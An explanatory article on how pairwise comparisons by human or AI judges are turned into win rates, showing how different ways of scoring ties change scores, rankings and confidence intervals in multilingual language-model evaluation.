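# Scoring open-ended answers across languages by side-by-side comparison with discounted ties

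## How two answers are compared and turned into a score

Pairwise comparison measures how well a language model writes by giving the same prompt to two models and asking a judge which answer is better. The judge can be a person or another language model (an AI judge), and in most set-ups it can call a tie. Evaluators repeat this over a few hundred prompts and compute a win rate, the share of comparisons credited to the model under test. Developers use win rates to rank models, check whether a round of training helped, and track quality across many languages at once. The win rate depends on how much credit a tie earns, which often goes unstated.

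### Why evaluators compare pairs

A short program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but a request for a travel post about Hawaii has no key because many different posts would be good. That request comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 test conversations that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They considered it extremely hard to write a rule-based program to mark such questions, and found that the older automatic metrics BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, didn't help either. Neural metrics also have trouble because, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, it is difficult to collect reference answers varied enough to cover all the valid ones.

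A judge can instead grade each answer alone, say from 1 to 10, but such grades tend to be coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 distinct scores, so two answers to the same prompt got identical scores in 67% of pairs. When the judge compared answers directly on 7,000 matched pairs, it nearly always named a winner, and its verdicts recovered information that the coarse grades had hidden. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) finds pairwise comparison most useful where there is no ground truth to score against, though it works best when the two outputs differ noticeably.

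Comparing answers in pairs is not always better than scoring them separately. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had ten language models judge the answers of 63 systems to 500 English prompts, in four formats, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. The mean rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.75 for scores from 0 to 100, 0.74 for five verbal grades, and 0.71 for side-by-side comparison with a reference model. The gap is small but statistically significant. Single grades are coarse, which is a problem when comparing just two answers, but averaging over 500 prompts probably removes much of that coarseness.

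Comparing every model with every other quickly requires a large number of comparisons. Sixty-three systems make 1,953 pairs, which over 500 prompts is nearly a million comparisons. Most benchmarks therefore compare each tested model with one fixed reference model (also called the baseline or anchor), which reduces the count to about 31,000. However, each score then describes the tested model only relative to that reference.

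### One evaluation, step by step

Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *TOWER+*, used this procedure to test a family of translation models on general conversation. Their prompts came from m-ArenaHard, a set of about 500 hard user requests machine-translated from English into other languages. They used the English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Russian versions, for a total of about 2,500 prompts per full run.

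The tested model and the reference model (here Qwen2.5 72B) both answer each prompt. An AI judge (here Llama 3.3 70B) then receives the prompt, both answers, and written instructions.

Those instructions differ a good deal between evaluations, and they affect how many ties the judge returns. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), models continue a passage of web text, and the judge must pick the continuation that is more fluent, coherent and consistent with the opening. The judge must ignore the fact that both continuations stop mid-sentence, and must reply only with A, B, or C, where C means "about equally good". *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) discourages ties by telling its judge that even a minor improvement must produce a winner. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) does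 not allow the judge to answer "tie" at all.

A program then reads the verdict, but sometimes it can't because the judge's reply doesn't follow the required format. In *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, the program queries the judge once more and records a tie if the second reply is also unreadable, so some ties in a results table can be formatting failures.

The judge then sees each pair a second time with the answers in opposite positions. This order swap addresses position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues measured the bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing the two similar answers to three AI judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first 75.0% of the time. The test was deliberately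 hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, and the models date from 2023. But the bias also appeared in the web-text evaluation of 2026, where the judge (Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model) preferred the continuation shown first 58.1% of the time, and its two orders agreed on 77.3% of matches.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) calls position swapping the most common remedy for position bias. Evaluators disagree, however, about what to record when the two orders conflict:

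- Call it a tie. Zheng and colleagues credit a win only to an answer that the judge prefers in both orders. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* follows the same rule, with a striking effect: the judge itself answered "about equally good" in 0.3% of calls, yet 22.8% of matches ended as ties. Almost all of them came from the swap.
- Average the two verdicts, as *LaoBench* does. A win in one order and a loss in the other still come to half a point. A win and a tie come to 0.75, where the stricter rule would record a plain tie.
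- Average the judge's grades before naming a winner. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) the judge grades both answers on six criteria, and the evaluators average the difference over both orders. A strong preference in one order can then outweigh a weak opposite one, and a tie needs a difference of exactly zero.
- Throw the pair away. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) removes inconsistent pairs from the count altogether. That leaves fewer comparisons, and the ones it drops are likely to be the close ones.

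Zheng and colleagues also describe a more aggressive approach that requires fewer judgments, in which each pair is judged once, in random order. Over many prompts, position bias then affects both models equally, though it can still make any single verdict wrong.

*JudgeLM* (2023) objects to recording a tie when the judge's verdict changes after the answers are swapped, because this requires judging every pair twice and doesn't make the judge more reliable. It proposes training the judge on examples in both orders instead, so that its verdicts depend on content rather than position. The objection is fair for single verdicts. Swapping stops position from favouring one model in the total, but when the two verdicts on a pair conflict, the evaluator still doesn't know which answer was better.

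### From verdicts to a score

Once every comparison has an outcome, the score is

S = (wins + λ × ties) / comparisons

where λ, the tie weight, is the credit for a tie. It runs from 0 (no credit) to 1 (the same credit as a win), and a tie is discounted whenever λ is below 1. Suppose a tested model meets the reference on ten prompts and wins five, ties three and loses two. Four rules are in common use.

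| Tie rule | Calculation | Tested model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 5 / 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| λ = 1/2 | (5 + 1.5) / 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Ties excluded | 5 / 7 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Net win rate | (5 − 2) / 10 | +0.30 | −0.30 |

With λ = 0, a tie counts against both models. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which ranks AI research agents, uses this rule and states it next to its formula. Because neither model gets credit for a tie, the two scores no longer add up to 1, so neither score can be found by subtracting the other from 1.

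Giving ties half credit (λ = 1/2) restores that symmetry. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) states the full rule under the name "Adjusted Win Rate", and *LaoBench* uses it too. Moving from no credit to half credit raises a score by half the share of ties. With the 22.8% tie rate in the web-text evaluation, the average increase would be 11.4 percentage points.

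Excluding ties means dividing wins by wins plus losses. This gives the same score as crediting each tie with the model's own win share among the decided comparisons, here 5/7, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed λ. A tie counts for more than half a win for a strong model and less than half for a weak one.

Net win rate, also called win-rate delta, is the share of wins minus the share of losses. It equals twice the half-credit score minus 1, so both rules always rank models in the same order. Zero means the models are level.

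The term "discounted ties" does not refer to any one of these. No standard benchmark gives it a fixed weight. *LaoBench* and the Adjusted Win Rate are similar in substance, and both state that a tie is worth half a win. On the ten comparisons above, a score "with discounted ties" could be anything from 0.50 to just under 0.80.

The term "win rate" is hardly more precise. In the same paper, Gera and colleagues give ties no credit when they rank systems but exclude ties when they compare two systems. *Probing Preference Representations* uses both rules in one formula. It keeps ties declared by the judge in the denominator but gives them no credit, and it excludes cases where the judge's verdicts conflict between the two answer orders.

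The *TOWER+* result shows why readers need the tie rule to interpret a score. The largest model in the family scored 54.52 against a reference fixed at 50.00, but the main text of the paper gives no tie rule. The model could have won 54.52% of comparisons and lost the rest or, if ties earned half credit, won 40% and tied about 29%. The one clue is that Rei and colleagues give Llama 3.3 a score of 13.15 against Qwen2.5 and elsewhere report an 86.85% win rate for Qwen2.5 over Llama 3.3, which is exactly 100 minus 13.15. That subtraction works if ties earned half credit, were left out, or didn't occur. If there were ties, it would be a mistake under λ = 0.

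Some evaluators avoid the problem by reporting results under several tie rules. *OpenING* (2024), a benchmark for mixed image and text generation, reports results without ties, with ties counted as 0 or as 0.5, and with every tie forced to a winner. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) scores its judges' accuracy with no credit for ties and again with half credit, so it can show that the pattern it reports does not come from the tie rule.

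### Where the pattern came from

Researchers were comparing generated text across languages before chatbots existed. *Déjà Vu* (2025) describes how machine-translation researchers spent two decades developing automatic metrics and human evaluation methods to do this. Most of today's benchmarks for free-form answers derive from three English-language projects.

MT-Bench (2023) has ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, coding and mathematics. Its pairwise mode lets the judge declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues published it alongside Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. They reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This finding did much to make AI judges acceptable.

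AlpacaEval (2023) made comparison with a single reference model the standard design. For each of its 805 instructions, a judge sees the two models' answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. When the judge is undecided, the probability is 0.5, so a tie gets half credit and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

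The scores were easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the reference model itself to be concise, and then to be verbose, its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They added a statistical correction that estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. With the correction, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Arena-Hard (2024) introduced harder questions and a more detailed verdict scale. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, removed the non-English ones, and used a language model to select 500 that require specific knowledge or real problem-solving. The judge first writes its own solution, then gives one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. A heavy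 loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and Li and colleagues keep both verdicts, giving 1,000 judgements per tested model. The reference model, an early GPT-4, scores 50.0 with an error margin of zero because its score is set by definition rather than measured. m-ArenaHard is a machine translation of this prompt set.

### Agreement and strength

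Nearly every evaluation of this kind uses agreement coefficients, which measure how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's κ, for two raters, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Fleiss' κ handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's α also handles missing ratings.

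κ corrects for agreement by chance. If each answer wins half the time, two raters choosing at random would agree on 50% of pairs, so 80% agreement gives a κ of 0.6. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five AI judges with human votes on about 4,000 pairs each and found a median κ of 0.217. The same judges were better at ranking the nine competing systems, with a median rank correlation of 0.667, though one judge's was only 0.167. Errors on single pairs can cancel out in a ranking, but only if they don't favour particular systems.

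The Bradley-Terry model turns many pairwise results into one strength value per model. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths, through the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B)). The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed results most likely. This lets an evaluator rank models that were never compared directly. Elo-style ratings are the same values on another scale. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 174.

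The basic form of the model handles only wins and losses, so an evaluator has to choose a value for ties. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* uses 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With those values, the ten comparisons above put the tested model about 108 Elo points ahead of the reference. If the evaluator counts the three ties as losses instead, the lead falls to zero.

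## One table of wins, ties and losses scored under four tie rules

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) published the shares of wins, ties and losses behind their win rates for each of 23 languages, so readers can rescore the results under any tie rule. They tested whether preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers ranked by quality, works in many languages at once by training several versions of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. One version learned from 230,000 prompts, 10,000 per language, through a reinforcement learning method called RLOO. The table below compares it with Gemma-1.1-7B-it, a Google model of similar size.

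Each language has 200 test prompts, all translations of the same English set. Professional annotators corrected the machine translations in five languages (Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish). The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, saw the two answers in random order. Its instructions defined a good answer as one that is in the right language, does what the prompt asks, makes sense, and is fluent and grammatical. It wrote a one-sentence comparison and then picked an answer or declared a tie. Every share in the results is a multiple of 0.5%, or one prompt in 200, which fits a single verdict per prompt. The ties are therefore probably ones the judge declared, not cases where its verdict changed when the answers were swapped.

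The table shows eight of the 23 languages and the average over all 23. Figures are percentages, except the net win rate, which is in percentage points.

| Language | Wins / ties / losses | λ = 0 | λ = 1/2 | Ties excluded | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 88.5 / 2.0 / 9.5 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.3 | +79.0 |
| Indonesian | 78.5 / 0.0 / 21.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 | +57.0 |
| Hebrew | 78.0 / 4.0 / 18.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 81.3 | +60.0 |
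| Polish | 73.5 / 2.0 / 24.5 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 75.0 | +49.0 |
| Turkish | 73.0 / 4.5 / 22.5 | 73.0 | 75.25 | 76.4 | +50.5 |
| Dutch | 69.0 / 2.0 / 29.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 70.4 | +40.0 |
| Japanese | 67.5 / 4.5 / 28.0 | 67.5 | 69.75 | 70.7 | +39.5 |
| English | 53.0 / 7.5 / 39.5 | 53.0 | 56.75 | 57.3 | +13.5 |
| Average of 23 | 69.5 / 4.2 / 26.3 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 72.5 | +43.2 |

In English the tested model won 106 prompts, tied 15 and lost 79. With no credit for ties it scores 106/200, or 53.0%. Half credit adds 7.5 wins, which gives 113.5/200, or 56.75%. Excluding ties leaves 185 prompts and a score of 106/185, or 57.3%. The net win rate is (106 − 79)/200, or +13.5 points.

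Dang and colleagues report the share of wins (λ = 0) alongside the net win rate. Their headline result against Gemma, 69.5%, would have been 71.6% with half credit for ties and 72.5% with ties excluded, a spread of three points even though the average tie rate was only 4.2%.

### When the tie rule changes the order

The tested model's lead over Gemma looks larger in Indonesian than in Hebrew if ties earn nothing (78.5 against 78.0), and larger in Hebrew if they earn half (80.0 against 78.5). To find the tie weight at which the order flips, set the two scores equal:

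0.785 + 0 × λ = 0.78 + 0.04 × λ

which gives λ = 0.005/0.04 = 0.125. Below that weight Indonesian is ahead, and above it Hebrew is. For any two results the crossover is

λ* = (W₁ − W₂) / (T₂ − T₁)

where W and T are the shares of wins and ties. At λ = 1 a score is simply the share of comparisons that the model didn't lose. So the order flips somewhere between 0 and 1 exactly when the result with more wins also has more losses. Indonesian has one more win than Hebrew (157 against 156) but seven more losses (43 against 36).

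Flips like this are rare in the Gemma comparison. The 23 languages make 253 pairs, and moving from no credit to half credit reverses only three of them: Indonesian and Hebrew, Polish and Turkish, and Vietnamese and French. The same change reverses 23 pairs in another table, where the reference model is the original Aya 23 8B and the tested model is a version trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of ranked answers. Dutch rises from 15th place to 9th, and Portuguese drops from joint 9th to 15th. The scores in that table are closer together, and ties are more common. They average 10.8% and range from 6.5% in Greek to 15.5% in Japanese, probably because the tested model started out as the reference model and the two still write similar answers.

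Reversals matter more when they affect a conclusion about training. Dang and colleagues trained three DPO versions on 50,000 prompts each, drawn from one, five or 23 languages, and compared them in English with the original model. The share of wins fell from 52.0% with one language to 50.5% with five and 44.5% with 23. They concluded that adding languages hurts English when the amount of data is fixed. But the five-language version also lost less often than the English-only one (28.5% against 33.5%), so the net win rate rose from +18.5 to +22.0, then fell to +8.0 with 23 languages. The drop at 23 languages appears in both the share of wins and the net win rate. The drop at five languages becomes a gain once a tie counts for more than about 0.23 of a win.

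The tie rule can also change how large an improvement looks. Before preference training, Aya 23 8B won 62.1% of comparisons with Gemma and lost 29.4%, on average over the 23 languages. Afterwards it won 69.5% and lost 26.3%. Dang and colleagues report this as a gain of 7.4 points, but losses fell by only 3.1 points, and ties fell by the other 4.3. If ties get half credit, the gain is about 5.2 points. Against Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the tie rate barely changed, so the gain is 5.8 points with no credit for ties and 5.6 with half credit. Training therefore seems to have helped more against Gemma if ties get no credit, but more against Llama if they get half.

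None of these gaps is large. An invented pair with many ties shows how far apart the rules can get. Suppose that two models each meet the same reference:

| Model | Wins / ties / losses | λ = 0 | λ = 1/2 | Ties excluded | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 50 / 10 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | +30 |
| B | 55 / 5 / 40 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 57.9 | +15 |

A and B score equally at λ = (55 − 40)/(50 − 5) = 1/3. A trails B by 15 points with no credit for ties, but leads by 7.5 with half credit and by about 22 with ties excluded. A score with λ = 0 can't reflect that A rarely loses and B often does.

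Two studies suggest that rankings usually stay similar despite ties or a change in how ties are scored. In a simulation, *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* added random ties to comparisons among five text-generation models. When half of all outcomes were ties, the resulting ranking still correlated at 0.8 with the ranking by average score. *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley--Terry Model* (2020) ranks urban neighbourhoods in Tanzania by deprivation, using people's pairwise judgements. The ranking obtained by settling each tie with a coin flip correlated at 0.993 with the ranking that gave ties half credit and at 0.995 with the one that discarded them.

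The simulation is a mild test, though, because random ties affect all models alike. The tie rule is more likely to change the ranking when scores are close and tie rates differ, as they do for A and B. The Tanzanian data are real, but even with a correlation of 0.99 over a long list, neighbouring models can swap places, which matters to an evaluator choosing between them.

### The algebra of the four rules

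Write W, T and L for the shares of wins, ties and losses, so that W + T + L = 1. Replacing T with 1 − W − L in the general score S = W + λT gives

S = λ + (1 − λ)W − λL

With tie weight λ, turning a tie into a win adds 1 − λ, and turning a tie into a loss subtracts λ. At λ = 0, a loss and a tie score the same. At λ = 0.125, where the Indonesian and Hebrew scores cross, a win gains seven times as much over a tie (0.875) as a tie gains over a loss (0.125), so Indonesian's one extra win exactly balances its seven extra losses.

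At λ = 1/2 the formula becomes

S = (1 + W − L) / 2

which is why half credit and the net win rate always give the same order. For English, (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.5675. A one-point difference in the half-credit score is a two-point difference in the net win rate, so a gain reported as net looks twice as big.

The reference model's score under the same rule is L + λT. Adding the two scores gives

W + L + 2λT = 1 − (1 − 2λ)T

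The two models' scores add up to 100% only if λ = 1/2 or there are no ties. In English with λ = 0, the tested model's 53.0% and Gemma's 39.5% add up to 92.5%.

As a result, a score of 50% no longer means that the models are evenly matched. With λ = 0, evenly matched models each score (1 − T)/2, which depends on the tie rate T. Dang and colleagues warn in a footnote that a win rate under 50% need not mean worse performance, and their tables contain an example. In Czech, the DPO model won 45.0% of comparisons with the original Aya 23 8B and lost 43.5%, so it was slightly ahead. In French, the RLOO model had a higher win rate against Llama 3, 46.0%, but it lost 48.5%, so it was slightly behind.

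Excluding ties gives W/(W + L), which depends only on the ratio of wins to losses, while half credit depends on the difference between them. The two rules usually produce the same order, but they can differ. Dutch (69.0 wins, 29.0 losses) has the larger difference and leads with half credit, while Japanese (67.5 wins, 28.0 losses) has the larger ratio and leads with ties excluded.

Medical statisticians face the same choice. Some clinical trials compare each treated patient with each control patient and record who did better, with a tie if neither did. The "win ratio" is wins divided by losses, which ignores ties. The "win odds" adds half the ties to each side before dividing. The "net benefit" is wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons. *Predicting Win‐Loss Probabilities for Composite Time‐to‐Event Outcomes* links the win odds to the net benefit: win odds = (1 + net benefit)/(1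 − net benefit). The same relation links the half-credit score to the net win rate, except that the half-credit score is a share and the win odds expresses it as odds.

*Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* argues that ignoring ties exaggerates how well a treatment works. Its example is the TRILUMINATE trial, which had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. Ignoring the ties gives a win ratio of 1.48, which is a win rate of 59.8% in the terms used for language models. Counting each tie as half a win gives win odds of 1.28, or a win rate of 56.0%. The 59.8% figure is accurate for pairs in which one patient did better, but it exaggerates the effect if readers apply it to all pairs.

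*The win ratio in cardiology trials* recommends reporting the difference between wins and losses alongside the ratio. In one of its examples, the EMPEROR-Preserved trial, 75.6% of comparisons were ties, because most patients in both groups survived without going to hospital for heart failure. Wins exceeded losses by 1.9 percentage points, which implies about 13.2% wins and 11.3% losses. The treatment's score is 53.9% if ties are excluded, 51.0% if they get half credit, and 13.2% if they get no credit, which would look very low to anyone expecting 50%.

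### How precise a score with ties is

Each comparison contributes 1 for a win, λ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average of the squares of these values is W + λ²T. Subtracting the square of their average, S², gives the variance of one comparison, and dividing by the number of comparisons N gives the variance of the score:

Var(S) = (W + λ²T − S²) / N

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) states the formula for λ = 1/2 and uses it to build confidence intervals. These intervals agreed with those from the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, and the intervals rely on a normal approximation, which works well with about a thousand comparisons and a score not too close to 0 or 1.

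For English with half credit, the variance is (0.53 + 0.25 × 0.075 − 0.5675²)/200 = 0.2267/200 = 0.00113. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.0337, or about 3.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 50.2% to 63.3%. Repeating the calculation for the other rules gives:

| Tie rule | English score | 95% interval | Score if the models were level |
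|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 53.0 | 46.1 to 59.9 | 46.25 |
| λ = 1/2 | 56.75 | 50.2 to 63.3 | 50 |
| Ties excluded (185 prompts) | 57.3 | 50.2 to 64.4 | 50 |
| Net win rate | +13.5 | +0.3 to +26.7 | 0 |

Under each of the last three rules, the tested model is about two standard errors ahead of Gemma, just enough to count as significant by the usual standard. The results agree because, as *An IPCW Adjusted Win Statistics Approach in Clinical Trials* (2025) explains, tests based on the win ratio, the win odds and the net benefit all contrast wins with losses, so they are equivalent in large samples. The choice of tie rule therefore changes how big the lead looks but barely affects the strength of the evidence for it.

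With λ = 0, the right comparison is with the reference model's own score of 39.5%, and the difference between the two models' scores is the net win rate. It is an easy mistake to compare the interval of 46.1 to 59.9 with 50 instead, which would lead an evaluator to conclude that the two models can't be separated.

Ties also affect the width of the interval. The variance formula can be rearranged as

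Var(S) = (S(1 − S) − λ(1 − λ)T) / N

The first part, S(1 − S), is the textbook formula for a proportion. The second part is zero for λ = 0, but with half credit it subtracts a quarter of the tie share. An evaluator who applies the textbook formula to a half-credit score therefore gets an interval that is too wide. The error is small for English, but for the invented model A, with 50% ties and 200 prompts, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points instead of the correct 2.3. *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley--Terry Model* similarly found considerably smaller variances in its own data with half credit than with coin flips, which turn every tie into a full win or loss.

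Excluding ties shrinks the sample. English drops from 200 prompts to 185, which hardly matters, but model A would drop from 200 to 100, and its score of 80% would have a standard error of 4 points. Ties contain no information about which model is better, so excluding them doesn't much weaken the evidence for a lead. It does make the estimate of the lead's size less precise, and a reader who sees only "80%, 200 prompts" will overestimate that precision.

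The tie rule changes whether Indonesian or Hebrew ranks higher, but these intervals give little confidence in either order. With half credit, Hebrew leads by 1.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4 points if the two languages are treated as independent. The data therefore don't show that the tested model's lead over Gemma differs between the two languages. The intervals also cover only the chance variation in which prompts were in the test. If GPT-4-Turbo systematically prefers one model's style, adding prompts will narrow the intervals without removing that bias.

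### Tie rates that differ between languages

A multilingual evaluation usually reports one score per language and an average, and readers compare the scores across languages. The comparison is valid only if a given score means the same thing in each language. With λ = 0 it doesn't, because the score of a model that wins as often as it loses depends on the tie rate.

The tie rates against Gemma run from 0% in Indonesian to 7.5% in English. Giving ties half credit instead of none raises English by 3.75 points and leaves Indonesian unchanged, which narrows the gap between them from 25.5 points to 21.75. Tie rates from human raters can vary far more across languages. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing AI judges, annotators called a tie on overall quality in 2.0% of Hindi pairs, 13.8% of English pairs and 33.5% of Urdu pairs.

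Applying the Hindi and Urdu figures to two hypothetical models shows how such rates affect a score. In both languages, the first model is exactly level with the reference, and the second wins 70% of the comparisons that have a winner.

| Tie rule | Level model, Hindi | Level model, Urdu | Stronger model, Hindi | Stronger model, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 49.0 | 33.3 | 68.6 | 46.6 |
| λ = 1/2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 63.3 |
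| Ties excluded | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Net win rate | 0 | 0 | +39.2 | +26.6 |

With λ = 0, the level model looks almost 16 points worse in Urdu than in Hindi, and the stronger model seems to be losing in Urdu. A developer might then collect more Urdu training data to fix a weakness that doesn't exist.

Half credit removes the problem for the level model, but the stronger model's score still moves towards 50% as ties increase. If the Urdu answers really were equally good a third of the time, the stronger model has less of an advantage in Urdu, and 63.3% is a fair summary. If the Urdu annotators were just readier to call a tie, the lower score is an artefact and excluding ties gives the better comparison. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because that depends on what a tie means to the person or model declaring it. The judge's instructions also matter, since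 *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that stricter instructions can turn real differences in quality into ties.

The average across languages has the same problems. Suppose a model won as often as it lost against its reference in all seven *PRIMEAPE* languages, with the tie rates of the human annotators. Its average score with λ = 0 would be 43.8%. Dropping Urdu from the test would raise the average to 45.5%, even though the model had not changed. With or without Urdu, the average would be 50% under half credit, and the average net win rate would be 0.

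When ties are excluded, the overall score can be calculated by averaging the 23 (or seven) language scores or by pooling all the decided comparisons first. Pooling gives less weight to languages with many ties. With 1,000 comparisons each at the *PRIMEAPE* tie rates, Hindi would contribute 980 decided comparisons and Urdu 665. The choice makes almost no difference for the Gemma table, where both methods give 72.5%. It could matter a good deal if tie rates were very uneven and the model did much better in some languages than in others. Under the other three rules, averaging and pooling give the same answer when every language has the same number of prompts.

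### What each rule is good for

Giving ties no credit measures only how often the tested model was strictly better. This is useful when matching the reference isn't enough, such as when deciding whether to replace a working model with a more expensive one. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* uses this rule and rounds every numerical test result to three decimals before comparing, so that a meaningless difference in later digits can't count as a win. The rule is a poor choice for comparing languages unless their tie rates are similar.

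Counting a tie as half a win is the safest default when reporting a single number. A score of 50% always means equal wins and losses, and averages behave sensibly. Half credit is also convenient for fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't allow ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) splits each tie equally between the two models for this reason. *CoArena* (2026), which rates AI agents from people's votes, calls half a win the standard approximation, but says a model with a separate tie parameter is appropriate when ties are frequent enough to estimate it.

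The net win rate is useful because its sign shows which model is ahead. It works well alongside a raw share of wins, as Dang and colleagues use it.

Excluding ties makes sense when a tie is weak evidence about the answers, for instance when ties include unreadable verdicts or when raters in one language are much more willing to call a tie. The resulting score covers only the comparisons that had a winner, so it needs to be reported with the number of ties. A model with three wins, one loss and 196 ties would score 75%.

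An evaluator can also let readers choose the tie rule by publishing the win share, the loss share and the number of prompts. The tie share is the remainder, and readers can calculate every score and interval in this section from those three numbers.

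## What a tie means in human votes and AI verdicts

A tie can mean that two answers are equally good. It can also mean that the prompt was too easy to separate the models, that the judge was unsure, or that the judge changed its verdict when the evaluator swapped the order of the answers. Giving each side half a win is fair if the answers are equal, but it hides the difference if the judge missed one.

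### How often people call a tie

*Déjà Vu* analyses 100,000 votes that Chatbot Arena collected between June and August 2024. Depending on the language, 27% to 43% of comparisons ended in a tie.

Ties have also become more common. They averaged 29% across the six most common languages (English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Russian) in 33,000 votes from April to June 2023, and 40% in the 2024 data. *Déjà Vu* treats the increase as a loss of signal, since people agree less about which answer is better as the gap in quality shrinks. It suggests that this style of voting either misses fine differences or includes a lot of real uncertainty. Better models are a plausible cause of the increase, but the voters and their prompts may have changed too.

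Tie rates also depend on what counts as a tie. Some sites let voters say that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts those votes separately and finds 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad", which would give a tie rate of 35.7% if merged. Differences in counting may partly explain why *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has only 20.4% ties among 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes.

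A "both are bad" vote gives no reason to rank either model higher, so a ranking can treat it as a tie. But it also means that neither answer met the voter's standard. With half credit for ties, two models that tie on every vote each score 50%, whether voters found both answers good or both bad every time.

### Do draws show that two models are equal?

Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that the players are equally strong. After each game, Elo changes a player's rating by K × (result − expected result). The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much each game can change a rating. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.64. If the two draw and K is 32, the higher-rated model loses about 4.5 points and the other gains the same amount.

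In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these adjustments make ratings more accurate. They used three sets of human votes: 106,000 on text chatbots (LMArena), 24,000 on models that search the web (SearchArena) and 30,000 on models that interpret images (VisionArena). Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

They went through the votes in date order, using the current ratings to predict each one as a win, loss or draw, then updating the ratings with the result. They tested four rating systems this way: Elo, an online version of Bradley-Terry, Glicko-2 (a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is) and TrueSkill (which Microsoft researchers designed to match Xbox players). Then they repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted those votes.

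| Rating system | SearchArena accuracy | VisionArena accuracy | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94 → 45.03 | 42.80 → 45.07 | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.28 → 47.29 | 46.96 → 47.46 | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95 → 47.91 | 46.88 → 47.03 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86 → 46.90 | 47.17 → 47.45 | 0.5% |

The accuracies are percentages of all votes, including draws, shown first with updates for draws and then without them. The last column averages over all three datasets and also includes accuracy on wins and losses alone. Tang and colleagues summarise the gain as 1–3%, and it was statistically significant in 18 of 23 cases.

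Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come merely from using less data. Ignoring draw updates also improved draw predictions for Elo, Glicko-2 and Bradley-Terry. Tang and colleagues had these systems predict a draw whenever the two models' expected results differed by less than a threshold, and the improvement held at every threshold they tried.

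The gains are small, though. Elo improved most, but it started as the least accurate system, and the others improved by about 1% or less. All four systems adjust ratings after every vote, so a misleading draw affects them immediately. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes at once might benefit less from leaving draws out.

#### Which prompts produce draws

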